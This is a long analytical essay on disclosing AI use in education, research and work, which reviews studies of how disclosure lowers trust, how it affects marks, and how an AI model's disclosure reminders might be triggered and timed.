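Glessmer (2025), an academic who discusses the paper on her blog, notes that students trusted a teacher who used AI less than one who used a teaching assistant, so they don't seem to object only because the professor handed the grading to someone else. People also trusted a person who used AI for a task less than they trusted an AI doing the same task alone, which a general dislike of machines can't explain.

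The researchers found that trust fell even when the disclosure was softened, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a student can't count on a module's disclosure requirement to remove the penalty. The drop was smaller among evaluators who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Evaluators who often used AI themselves lost as much trust as the others did.

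Trust fell further when a third party revealed someone's AI use, for instance after running a detector, than when the person disclosed it themselves. Ober gives no figure for the difference.

### Why trust falls

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty through legitimacy, the perception that what someone does is proper for their role. People expect a professor to read the essays and a designer to do the designing. Admitting AI use draws attention to a departure from that expectation, which makes people wary of relying on the person. Three of the 13 experiments supported this explanation.

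A follow-up, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into whether the person does the job the way people normally do, whether they care about doing it well, and whether the result reflects their own judgment. The researchers asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol.

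Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a fall of about 15%. The experiment was small, and a calculation from the published figures puts the true difference between about 0.04 and 0.82. A replication found the same pattern. But a dismissal letter is an unusually harsh test, because people who wouldn't mind AI help with an essay may think it callous to use a chatbot to fire a colleague.

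The disclosure also made the director seem less typical, less committed and less authentic. The researchers think people first notice that the behaviour is unusual and then doubt the person's effort and sincerity. They acknowledge that they measured these impressions but did not vary them separately, so the order is unproven.

In interviews, they asked 130 people about an acquaintance who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate, and the other 54 had none. An average can hide this kind of split, but for a user who discloses to a single lecturer or manager, it means the reaction is partly a matter of luck.

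### How colleagues judge AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Workers expected colleagues to think less of them for using AI, and evaluators did rate an employee who got help from AI as less competent, less diligent and lazier than one who got help from another source or had no help. This agrees with the comparison between AI and the teaching assistant, but the experiments measured reactions to AI use and did not compare different ways of disclosing it.

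The low opinions also affected hiring. In an experiment described on the team's poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), people who did not use AI hired AI users at a lower rate. Participants had an incentive to choose carefully, so this is stronger evidence than a rating of an imaginary colleague.

Other researchers have found similar penalties when they kept the work identical. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI to write the code, and that the penalty was greater for women and older workers. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty both for messages that people wrote with AI assistance and for messages that AI wrote entirely.

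The penalty depends on the kind of work. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), which analysed 990 evaluations, found that disclosure hurt readers' perceptions most for social and interpersonal writing. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people criticize AI use far less for practical tasks such as coding and scheduling. A user who discloses AI help with a condolence letter probably risks more than one who discloses it for a spreadsheet formula.

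### What it does to marks

The research organization foundry10 tested how teachers and students react to AI help with an application essay. It asked 425 American high school teachers and 523 teenage college applicants to read the same paragraph. Before they read it, foundry10 randomly told each reader that the student had used ChatGPT, worked with an admissions coach or received no help. *How Readers Evaluate AI-Assisted Essays* (Thacker, 2026) gives the average ratings on a five-point scale.

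| | ChatGPT | Coach | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.42 | 3.86 | 4.04 |
| Ethics | 2.86 | 3.57 | 4.04 |
| Authenticity | 3.09 | 3.68 | 3.98 |
| Likability | 3.27 | 3.55 | 3.65 |

Help from the coach lowered the ethics rating by 0.47 points, and help from ChatGPT lowered it by 1.18, about two and a half times as much. But readers may be less forgiving of AI in a personal statement than in coursework, because a personal statement is meant to show who the applicant is. Also, nobody in the experiment was awarding a mark.

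Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson interviewed 33 academics in southern China about how they grade work when they suspect AI use or a student declares it. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* (2025), some took marks off even when the assessment allowed AI. One argued that if two students produced equally good assignments, the one who hadn't used AI was more capable and deserved a higher mark. Humanities lecturers were more critical.

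When someone pointed out that the guidelines allowed declared AI use, the academics changed their minds. Some of the penalty may come from markers who haven't thought about their university's rules, and universities could fix that fairly easily. Luo and Dawson propose that lecturers deduct marks only if AI prevented students from demonstrating what the task was meant to assess. On that principle, a language student could lose marks for generated prose, while a biology student who used the same help might not.

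An experiment could measure how many marks students lose on average by declaring AI use, which interviews can't show. Researchers would give many lecturers the same essay, with a declaration of permitted AI use attached to a random half of the copies. If lecturers' marks for one essay typically vary by about 8 points out of 100, around 110 lecturers in each group would usually be enough to detect a 3-point penalty.

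### Results that point the other way

Disclosure can increase trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues on research abstracts. Without a disclosure statement, readers speculated about where the text came from. A statement settled their suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy. Human-written abstracts edited by a language model were rated clearest, while fully generated ones were rated lowest for quality and trust.

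This may differ from the Arizona experiments because readers assume different things when they see no statement. A client who assumes that a designer works by hand learns something unwelcome from a disclosure, while a reader who already suspects that AI wrote an abstract may be relieved to learn that it only edited the text. But Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when evaluators already knew that AI was involved, so prior suspicion can't be the whole explanation.

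The amount of detail may matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version reduced trust and subscriptions, although both versions led readers to check sources more often. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect of the one-line version. If the result holds up, universities that demand the exact prompt are asking for the kind of disclosure that reduces trust the most.

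*Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) reviews several of these studies and reports that disclosure had mixed effects in advertising. It also notes that its evidence comes only from American, Dutch and British samples. A penalty is still the most common finding, but its size in any given classroom or office is hard to predict.

### When disclosure pays

Suppose a student cares only about their own interests and is allowed to use AI if they declare it. Disclosing is certain to do them some harm, D. Staying silent harms them only if someone exposes them, which has probability p and does harm E. The average harm from silence is p × E, so disclosure is better for the student only when p is greater than D/E. If exposure is twice as harmful as disclosure, the probability of exposure must be above 50% for disclosure to be the better choice.

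The ratio can't be calculated without a published figure for E, but the experiments do set a minimum for it. The professor lost 16% of students' trust by disclosing. Exposure could destroy at most 100%, which would put the threshold at 16/100, or 16%. For the graphic designer, the minimum is 20%. Exposure is unlikely to destroy all trust, so the real thresholds are probably much higher. Judged on trust alone, people with a small chance of exposure do better by saying nothing.

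A formal sanction changes this. In the table, disclosure is assumed to lower trust by 16 points, as it did for the professor, and exposure to lower it by 24. The 24 is invented, and so are the points for each sanction, which represent how much trust the student would give up to avoid it. They can exceed 100 because a student might rather lose one lecturer's trust completely than fail a module.

| Sanction after exposure | Cost of the sanction | Total cost of exposure | Disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above |
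|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 67% |
| Lower mark | 40 | 64 | 25% |
| Failed module | 136 | 160 | 10% |
| Removal from the degree | 776 | 800 | 2% |

Universities can't always prove what a lecturer has discovered. If they punish only half of the exposed students, the failed module counts for 68 instead of 136, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 17%.

The sanction has this effect only if disclosing protects the student from it. Where the module bans AI, a student who discloses may fail too. If so, the student loses 16 + 136 = 152 by disclosing and 160 if exposed, so disclosing is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 95%. A harsher penalty pushes that threshold closer to 100%.

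The chance of exposure is probably low for a single, carefully checked essay. LSE's *Staff FAQs on the use of GenAI in teaching, learning and assessment* says markers cannot reliably detect AI use in unsupervised coursework. In an experiment reported in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, readers could not tell AI-written application essays from human ones and scored the AI essays slightly higher. The chance is much higher for students who leave obvious signs of AI use in their work, like the invented footnotes in the Kassel case.

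Some of the academics Luo and Dawson interviewed deducted marks for AI use they suspected but hadn't confirmed, so students who stay silent can lose marks too. If suspicion lowers unexposed students' marks by 8 points on average, the chance of exposure above which disclosure is the better choice, with no sanction, falls from 67% to 50%. A student who would feel bad about hiding the truth has a further reason to disclose.

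Long working relationships may favour disclosure as well. If an employee sends the same manager 24 AI-assisted reports a year, with a 5% chance of exposure each time, the chance of at least one exposure during the year is about 71%. If the manager's trust falls only once, when the employee first mentions AI, then disclosure is better for the employee even without a sanction. Schilke and Reimann studied first encounters between people who were largely strangers, so their results don't show whether trust recovers or keeps falling.

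### Is it fair to remind an honest user?

Suppose two students use the same assistant for the same history essay, in a module that allows AI if they declare it. One reads the assistant's reminder and declares the help, while the other ignores the reminder and is never caught. If the lecturer marks down AI use, the honest student gets the lower mark for equal work. The assistant has then steered a user towards a penalty, and conscientious users are the most likely to receive it. If the results on identical code apply more widely, women and older workers would be penalised most, although according to Thacker the foundry10 experiment found no difference by the applicant's apparent race or gender.

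Schilke and Reimann similarly argue that mandatory disclosure without strong enforcement places an undue burden on the people who comply. A reminder comes with no enforcement, so it could add to that burden by leading more people to disclose while making concealment no riskier.

One reply is that the student has to follow the rule whether or not the assistant mentions it. The student who stays silent gets a better mark only by breaking a rule that both students accepted, and an assistant that kept quiet to protect users from the penalty would help hide the obligation from them. This is a moral argument, and no experiment can settle it. It works well where a rule exists, but an employee with no policy to follow may disclose just to be safe and lose a manager's trust when disclosure wasn't required.

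A defender of reminders can also point out that being found out is worse than disclosing. The main evidence is from the University of Arizona. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) reports this finding, and the researchers suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. A student interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) likewise described the discovery of a teacher's undisclosed AI use as a reason to seek help elsewhere. But this alone doesn't make disclosure the better choice, because exposure might be very unlikely. The argument is much more convincing for students who could fail a module than for a freelance designer who risks only a client's good opinion.

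The penalty may also shrink as disclosure becomes common. If people distrust AI users because AI use seems unusual, they should become less suspicious once it seems normal. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of coworkers' reactions to AI-assisted performance, argues that people can infer less from who uses AI as the tools become standard. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research in which trust penalties appeared when people believed they were seeing a mix of AI and non-AI content. That mix might become less common if nearly everyone used AI and said so.

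So far this is mostly a prediction. Frequent AI users should already find AI use normal, yet they penalized other users as much as anyone did. Perhaps they still think it's unusual because so few people around them admit to it. In that case, more disclosure would reduce the penalty even though more use has not, but the first people to disclose would still be penalized, and most of the benefit would go to those who disclose later.

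Some teachers have removed the penalty for disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Assessing students' academic writing when AI can produce first draft* describes a course where students can use AI or avoid it without losing marks, and only concealing it is penalized. If the teacher keeps to that rule, D is zero as far as marks are concerned, so any chance of a sanction for concealment makes disclosure worthwhile. A student who reads the reminder in time can ask whether declaring AI use affects marks. If it does, the student can write the essay without AI and avoid both the disclosure penalty and the risk of being caught concealing AI use.

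## Does disclosure give teachers, employers and readers what they need?

Suppose a student declares that AI wrote their essay on the Peasants' Revolt, and the lecturer doesn't think less of them for it. The lecturer still has to mark the essay. If the mark is supposed to show how well the student can explain a historical event, the declaration only makes clear that this essay can't show that.

Provenance norms protect several interests, and honest disclosure does much more for some of them than for others.

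| Interest | Does truthful disclosure satisfy it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a person's own skill | Partly | The marker can set aside what the AI did, but may have little left to judge. |
| Learning from doing the work | Not at all | The student has still missed the practice. |
| Fair competition | Partly | Judges can allow for AI help only among people who admit it. |
| Credit | Fully, if the statement is specific | Readers stop crediting the person with the AI's work. |
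| Accountability for errors | Not at all | The person who signs the work has to answer for it either way. |
| Readers' ability to judge how far to trust a text | Partly | Readers also need to know which parts the AI affected and who checked them. |
| An employer's confidentiality | Not at all | The information has already left the company. |
| An employer's ownership | Partly | The employer can check its rights and contracts before using the text. |

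### Skill and learning

Ansari (2026) argues in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* that universities should ask what an assessment is meant to establish instead of whether a human produced the work. A supervised exam shows what students can do unaided, while an essay written at home with AI shows how good their work can be with the tools available. A declaration helps the marker tell which of these a piece of work shows, but it can't make an AI-assisted essay show what the student can do unaided.

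Ansari describes a compulsory university course, with 1,066 students over five years, that replaced a take-home exam with a supervised one. Between 2.1% and 5.7% of students failed the take-home exam each year from 2021 to 2024, when they could use AI. In 2025, 18.4% failed the supervised exam. Other things also changed that year, and a supervised exam may be harder for reasons unrelated to AI. But even if every student had honestly disclosed their AI use in the take-home exam, the examiners wouldn't have known who would fail without it.

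Disclosure is more useful when the AI did something the task isn't meant to assess. If a student says that AI corrected the spelling in a chemistry report, the marker can still judge the chemistry.

Disclosure does nothing for learning. In a randomized trial of nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye, which Ansari also describes, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group on maths practice problems, but about 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students who used a tutoring version with safeguards improved even more in practice and did no worse than the control group on the exam.

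*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined how long students spent on maths problems before and after ChatGPT's release. In unsupervised work, the time they spent on word problems that AI could easily solve fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, but it didn't fall in supervised work. Even if the students who rushed had declared their AI use honestly, they would have practised no more. In the Turkish trial, the way the AI helped mattered.

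### Competition and credit

If two people apply for a scholarship and only one used AI, an honest declaration lets the judges take that into account. But a third applicant who hides their AI use gains an advantage over both. Disclosure also can't give everyone access to the same tools. Ansari points out that an assessment open to AI is unfair unless the university provides the tools, since some students can't afford the better ones.

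Disclosure works best for questions of credit. In *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026) explain that unearned credit is such a problem in research because jobs, promotions and grants depend on credit. A researcher who wanted to claim a paper they hadn't written used to need the real writer to keep quiet, but now they can use an AI, which won't complain.

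A specific statement mostly solves this problem, but a vague one doesn't. Earp and colleagues discuss an academic, whom the researcher Kendall first identified, who published articles on apparently unrelated topics. In a typical acknowledgement, he stated that ChatGPT had partially generated the article and that he had edited it. Readers couldn't tell whether the AI had written 1% of the text or all of it, even though he may have followed the disclosure rules perfectly.

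If a model reproduces someone's idea without naming them, even a precise disclosure statement can't credit that person. The researcher may not know the idea came from someone else.

### Errors, trust and secrets

Authors are responsible for a wrong dosage in a medical article whether or not they disclose using AI, because an AI can't be held accountable. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) therefore argues that publishers' rules should focus on accountability instead of reporting AI use. It would not require authors to disclose brainstorming with AI, because they remain responsible for the study they design and carry out.

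Disclosure can help readers look for errors if it is detailed enough. Ansari discloses that a language model extracted information from each of the study's 96 sources and suggested how to classify it, and that Ansari then reviewed the results. Ansari also warns readers to check individual values against the original sources before quoting them, so they know which figures might be wrong and what to do about it. They would learn very little from a statement like "ChatGPT helped to improve the readability of this paper".

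Disclosure is also not a reliable sign to readers that the authors are open about everything else. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that papers with an AI disclosure did not reliably share their code or data, even when the authors named the tool and described its purpose.

If a user gives an AI confidential material, disclosing the AI use afterwards may help limit the damage, but it can't undo the breach. According to Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*, the US National Institutes of Health bars reviewers from using language models to assess grant applications, because uploading an application to an online tool breaches confidentiality.

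### An essay where AI is banned

*Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) describes two sections of an economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that had the same homework but opposite rules on AI. Students in the one o'clock section could use AI if they identified the text it generated, for example with a different coloured font. The syllabus for the ten o'clock section warned that using AI as a substitute for their own intellectual and creative work was cheating. Labelling AI text in that section would have given the teacher evidence of cheating.

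Suppose a student whose course bans AI-written essays asks an assistant for one and gets it with the note "Your course may require you to say that you used AI." The student could take this to mean that disclosure is enough. Disclosing would make the student honest about breaking the rule, but the lecturer would still have none of the student's own work to mark.

The course may not allow AI at all. A student who learns this before submitting can write their own essay, although they may find it hard to avoid drawing on the AI's essay if they have already read it. If they have already submitted the AI's essay, declaring it may lead to some leniency, but they can't count on that.

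Ansari's collection of 55 policy documents gives a rough idea of how often a reminder that mentions only disclosure would mislead. Four ban AI by default, while 17 rely mainly on disclosure. Another 14 leave the decision to individual staff or programmes, so students covered by those could easily have a lecturer who bans it. The collection is mostly from English-speaking countries and includes about ten publishers' policies, so it can't show what share of students face a ban. Such a reminder is most misleading for students who do face one, and they have the most to lose from following it.

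### What 57 students can show

Rojas and colleagues designed the two sections as an experiment. The same instructor taught both on the same days, with the same slides, assignments and exams. The 29 students in the one o'clock section were allowed to use AI if they disclosed it, and got half a lecture on how to use it well. The 28 in the ten o'clock section weren't allowed to use AI, and got half a lecture on studying without it.

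The researchers found no detectable difference in scores on the two supervised exams, which students took on paper without notes or technology. On the second exam, the AI section scored 0.2 points lower after adjusting for earlier grades. Based on the published margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 points lower to nearly 5 higher. For many students, 5 points would be half a grade or more.

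The results make a very large loss unlikely. A 17% fall, like the one in Türkiye, would have been about 15 points in the Amherst experiment. But the students had guidance on how to use AI, and the researchers think students in both sections probably used it for homework whatever the rules were. The experiment therefore compares two policies more than it compares students with and without AI.

With about 310 students in each section, the researchers could usually have detected a difference of 2 points. Even then, they would have been comparing only two classes. They chose the afternoon section for the AI policy because earlier afternoon classes had done slightly worse. Half of the morning students were transfers, compared with about a quarter of the afternoon students. Researchers could deal with such differences by randomly assigning the policies within many pairs of sections.

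The AI section scored 15 to 23 points higher, depending on the adjustments, on questions students answered electronically during class. The policy may have made students more engaged, or they may have been more alert because the section met at one o'clock.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because the students who had to disclose also got permission and training. The instructor's method of measuring skill is more informative. Homework scores were high in both sections, but supervised exams made up 60% of the grade, so the instructor could find out what students knew about economics without relying on their honesty about AI.

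### Should coursework require an acknowledgement?

Salisbury and Zaphir, learning designers at the University of Queensland, think universities should not make students acknowledge AI use. In *Four common arguments for acknowledging AI use (and why they are wrong)* (2025), they respond to the claims that acknowledgements protect integrity, show responsible use, teach students to use AI, and help teachers understand what students do with it.

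On integrity, they point out that a student can meet the requirement by acknowledging that AI generated the entire assignment, while another can appear to meet it by falsely writing "I did not use AI." If teachers then mark down the students who admit using it, the university rewards those who lie.

These are good reasons not to rely on acknowledgements, but acknowledgements still have some use. Rules that depend on honesty help people who want to follow them, even though liars can break them. A signed statement also gives the university something to hold a student to if other evidence of AI use emerges. In the Kassel case, the student's declaration that he had worked without help was central to the court's finding of deception.

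Salisbury and Zaphir also argue that a long list of prompts doesn't show good judgment, and that students won't learn to use AI by filling in a form. A teacher at Virginia Tech reached a similar conclusion after requiring disclosure in four graduate courses. *Designing for Honest AI Use* (2026) reports that some students used the checklist as intended, while others continued to use AI without disclosing it, and the teacher referred some cases for academic misconduct. Many students had no clear way to tell whether AI was helping or undermining their learning. The teacher still favours disclosure, but combined with lessons that help students tell the difference.

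The Queensland designers see some merit in using acknowledgements to learn what students do. But they expect the information to be poor, because keen students will write pages, average students will admit to trivial uses, and uninterested students will lie.

*How Software Engineering Students Use LLMs to Write Research Papers* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) examines 146 disclosure statements that didn't count towards students' grades. Most students reported using AI to improve their grammar, style and formatting. Fewer mentioned help with ideas or research methods. A teacher could conclude that students need more help with academic writing. But students may be more willing to admit to these harmless uses, and the researchers had no record of what the students really did.

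Universities can reasonably require students to acknowledge AI use when AI is allowed and a teacher will use what students report, for example to decide what to teach next. The case for relying on these acknowledgements as the main protection against cheating is weak.

### A manuscript whose language AI edited

A Brazilian biologist writes a manuscript in English and asks an assistant to correct its grammar and make it easier to read. The ideas and the data are her own, and she checks every change.

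The general argument for disclosure in research is that other scientists need to know how researchers got a result before they can assess or repeat it. Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, accept this but would make disclosure mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. A researcher who asks a model to classify 200 interviews clearly meets both conditions. The biologist uses AI intentionally, but Resnik and Hosseini don't count editing for grammar, spelling or organization as substantial, so she could choose whether to disclose it.

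In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues withdraw their earlier support for mandatory disclosure. They argue that AI editing is becoming as ordinary as spell-checking, which authors don't disclose. Readers would need to know which sentences the AI changed, and no author can realistically keep track of that. They also say that editors have nothing to check, because no journal bans AI language help. Disclosure might also lead reviewers to guess that an author isn't a native English speaker and judge the paper more harshly.

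The last argument is probably the best, since it concerns harm to people who have done nothing wrong. A weaker one is that mandatory disclosure is superfluous because journals can't enforce it. Journals can't reliably detect whole paragraphs written by AI either, yet Hosseini and colleagues treat those differently. They also assume that a chatbot makes only the kind of edit an author requests, although they accept that it can introduce errors.

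Even careful authors have difficulty telling which AI assistance they must disclose. Matsubara (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar. The biologist asked for both in the same message. According to Hosseini and colleagues, *Nature* exempts AI copy editing, while authors submitting to *Science* are supposed to mention it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements. If *Nature* rejects her paper and she sends it to *Science*, she will have to add a statement about work she did months earlier.

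Researchers disagree about who should see the statement. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors always give editors a full account, but tell readers only when AI could have affected the science. Hosseini and colleagues want any voluntary disclosure hidden from editors and reviewers until the journal has accepted the paper. Earp and colleagues favour a declaration with every submission, including those that didn't use AI, to make such statements routine. They oppose requiring authors to submit all their prompts for ordinary writing help, partly because people may think less freely when they expect others to read their conversations.

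Hiding the statement during review protects the biologist from bias, and publishing it later still informs readers. But journals decide whether to do this, and she has to follow the rule of the journal she chooses, even if disclosure adds little in her case. A disclosure reminder suits her because she can look up the rule, and complying with it usually takes one or two sentences.

### A client report drafted by AI

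A consultant pastes a client's unpublished sales figures into a chatbot and asks for a 20-page market report. The assistant writes it and adds, "Your employer may require you to disclose that you used AI." The consultant puts "Prepared with AI assistance" on the title page and sends it to the client.

The client now knows to read the report with some caution, and may trust the consultant less. But the client most needs to know whether anyone checked the figures and whether the recommendations reflect the consultant's own judgment. "AI drafted this report, and Maria Lopez checked every figure against your accounts" would be much more useful than disclosing AI use alone. Most of the added value is in the second half, which the client would want to know even if no AI had been involved. Disclosing AI use on the title page doesn't excuse the firm if the report turns out to be wrong.

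The client may also object to paying for ten days of work when the report took an afternoon. Disclosure lets them raise the objection, but it doesn't settle what the report is worth.

The more serious problem may be the sales figures. If the firm promised to keep them confidential and hadn't approved the chatbot for client data, the consultant broke that promise by sending them to the assistant. The reminder drew attention to the finished text rather than to this breach. An assistant can't warn about confidential figures until the user has sent them, but it could discourage the user from sending more. The firm can better prevent the problem by telling its staff which tools they can use for client data.

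Ownership is less urgent, because the firm can usually settle it before delivering the report. If the contract promises the client exclusive rights to the text, the firm needs to check that it can grant them, since copyright law in some countries protects only what a person wrote. The consultant therefore needs to tell a manager about the AI before telling the client.

### Can disclosure license worse behaviour?

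A student who has declared AI use might feel free to use more of it. Research on conflicts of interest gives some reason to worry about this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosing a conflict could make advice more biased.

Cain's dissertation describes an experiment with 147 students who guessed the value of coins in a jar or advised others on their guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely, while guessers saw it only briefly from about three feet away. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their guesser was accurate, but others earned more when the guess was too high.

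*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers helped people guess the value of jars of money, which contained $18.16 on average. Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested an average of $16.48. Those who gained from high guesses suggested $20.16 when the guesser didn't know about this conflict of interest, and $24.16 when the guesser did. Disclosure increased the average overstatement from $2 to $6. Guessers didn't lower their estimates enough to compensate, so they earned less when they knew about the conflict.

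One explanation is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned. Another is that advisers exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say. In a later study, participants judged misleading advice less unethical when the adviser had first disclosed a conflict of interest, which supports the first explanation.

A disclosure statement about AI could have a similar effect. A student who plans to write "I used AI to support my work" may feel that this warns the lecturer, and so let the AI write another three pages. The academic with the long list of papers may have reasoned this way, but nobody knows how much he wrote himself, so his case is a poor test of the theory.

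The comparison is limited because the advisers revealed a reason to mislead people but not how much they had exaggerated, whereas a student who declares that AI wrote the entire essay has little left to hide. Vague statements are more of a concern. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that the experiments in which disclosure worked well made it unrealistically easy to identify a liar. Real advisers can usually claim that they believed their advice. A student who writes "AI supported my work" can similarly claim to have been honest, while someone could check "AI drafted sections two and three" against the chat record.

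People also choose to use AI, whereas the advisers in the coin experiment couldn't avoid their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested how much this choice matters by having advisers help other people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When the advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse. On average, they overstated the number by about 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it.

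In the next experiment, advisers could turn down the payment scheme that created the conflict. Without disclosure, 63% accepted it. When they had to disclose it, only 33% did, and the average overstatement fell from about 62 dots to 8. Among advisers who accepted the scheme, those who disclosed the conflict were not significantly more biased than those who didn't, though the two groups totaled only 48 people.

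By analogy, students who know from the start that they will have to disclose AI use might use less of it. The requirement could then protect learning indirectly, which a statement written afterwards can't do. It could also discourage good uses, such as asking for an explanation of a difficult article. Neither team studied coursework or AI use, so this is only a possibility. Students would also have to know about the requirement before they ask for the essay, so a reminder at the end comes too late.

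### Who is responsible?

The user has the main duty to disclose, because they know where the work is going, can look up the rule, and claim authorship when they submit it. A student who signs a false declaration is responsible for it whether or not an assistant reminded them to disclose.

Institutions have to write rules that people can find and understand. Journals that ask authors to disclose editing but not grammar checks leave them to work out where one ends and the other begins. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025) advises authors to disclose when in doubt and, in fair exchange, asks journals to be clearer that they won't punish authors for doing so. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes an international consultation intended to produce a common standard, which would save authors from learning a new rule for every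 journal.

Institutions also control the measures that disclosure can't replace. A history department that wants to know whether students understand the Peasants' Revolt can ask them about their essays in person. Ansari recommends combining open assignments with such checks, but warns that they take a lot of staff time and can disadvantage students who aren't native speakers or who need accommodations. These drawbacks help explain why a department might prefer a declaration form, even though it learns much less from one. Salisbury and Zaphir also make educators responsible for teaching responsible AI use.

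The company that decides how the assistant behaves has a small share of the responsibility for disclosure. The assistant can describe its own contribution accurately and mention that the user's course or employer may ban AI, limit it or require disclosure. It can't find out whether a student was honest with the lecturer, and it shouldn't claim that a declaration will make the work acceptable.

Some people would say the company has no duty to remind users, since nobody expects a word processor to remind students about plagiarism, though a word processor doesn't write the essay. Others would say a company that earns money from ghostwritten coursework should do far more than remind students. Cain and Banker warn that relying on disclosure can displace efforts to remove the underlying conflict of interest, and an AI company could likewise point to its reminders as evidence that it had dealt with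 the problem. The company could do more for students who want to learn by offering a good tutor like the one in the Turkish trial, but students who only want a finished essay would probably not choose it.

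## When and how should an assistant remind?

Anyone designing a disclosure reminder must decide what triggers it, when it appears, what it contains, how often it repeats, and whether practical help comes with it. These choices affect one another. For example, a reminder under every reply has to be very short, so it has less room to be useful than one that appears once per essay.

### Whom to remind, and how often

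Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people each ask an assistant for help with a piece of writing. Thirty of them will submit the result somewhere that has a disclosure rule, and ten of those thirty don't know about the rule. If the assistant reminds all 100, it can inform only those ten, because the others either have no rule to follow or already know about it.

The assistant could instead wait until a user mentions a course, a journal or an employer. Say 32 users do, including eight of the ten who need the information. If the assistant also waited until it had written or substantially rewritten some of the text, 20 users might remain, seven of whom need the information.

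| When the assistant reminds | Reminders | Users informed | Useless reminders per user informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every request | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| After a mention of a course, journal or employer | 32 | 8 | 3 |
| After such a mention, if the AI wrote or rewrote text | 20 | 7 | About 2 |

"Useless" is a little harsh, since some users who learned the rule will have forgotten it. Counting those users as helped would improve all three ratios.

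The extra condition in the last row matches the exemption for language editing, which Ahmetoglu and colleagues found typical of the policies of 11 major publishers. The assistant can apply this condition without knowing which rule the user must follow, though it will occasionally fail to remind someone whose journal requires disclosure of even light editing.

A mention of an employer can be a poor trigger for a reminder. Someone who asks for an email requesting parental leave, for example, probably has no disclosure rule to follow. The phrase "for my module" or a pasted assignment brief is a much better sign that a rule applies. Users who deliberately hide where the text is going won't trigger a reminder, but most of them presumably know the rule already.

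Repeating reminders can undo the benefit of a good trigger. If each of the 32 users sends four messages about the same piece of writing and gets a reminder every time, the assistant gives 128 reminders to inform eight people. That is 15 useless reminders per person informed, which is worse than reminding all 100 users once. One reminder per piece of writing is a sensible default, with a second only if something important changes, such as a grammar check turning into a full rewrite.

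### Early or late

An early reminder is most useful to a student whose module bans AI. If the student first asks for help with a plan, the assistant can include the reminder in that reply, perhaps weeks before the deadline. If the first message asks for the whole essay, the assistant can put the reminder above the essay, so the student still gets everything at once but can check the rule before reading on. A reminder at the top is harder to ignore than one at the bottom, and so more likely to annoy people. Nobody seems to have compared the two positions.

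Users may forget an early reminder by the time they submit, whereas the exam reminders in China came just before the task. A chatbot can rarely detect when a user submits, but a request for a final proofread or for the manuscript in a journal's format sometimes means that submission is near. If the first reminder was weeks ago, that is a good time to repeat it.

### A sentence, a form or a draft

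A user who gets only a one-sentence reminder still has to find the rule, decide whether it applies and write the statement. DAISY, the disclosure form for academic papers, makes the statement easier to write. Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed it with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written a disclosure statement. Most of those who didn't work in human-computer interaction sketched a simple form to fill in around the time they submit a manuscript, and one of the 11 said that it "should not be another obstacle".

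Authors using DAISY rate how much AI helped with each of six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and can add notes on what it did and where. They also list the tools they used, the material they gave those tools, and how they checked the results. DAISY then produces a statement they can edit. The researchers estimate that the form takes 5 to 10 minutes.

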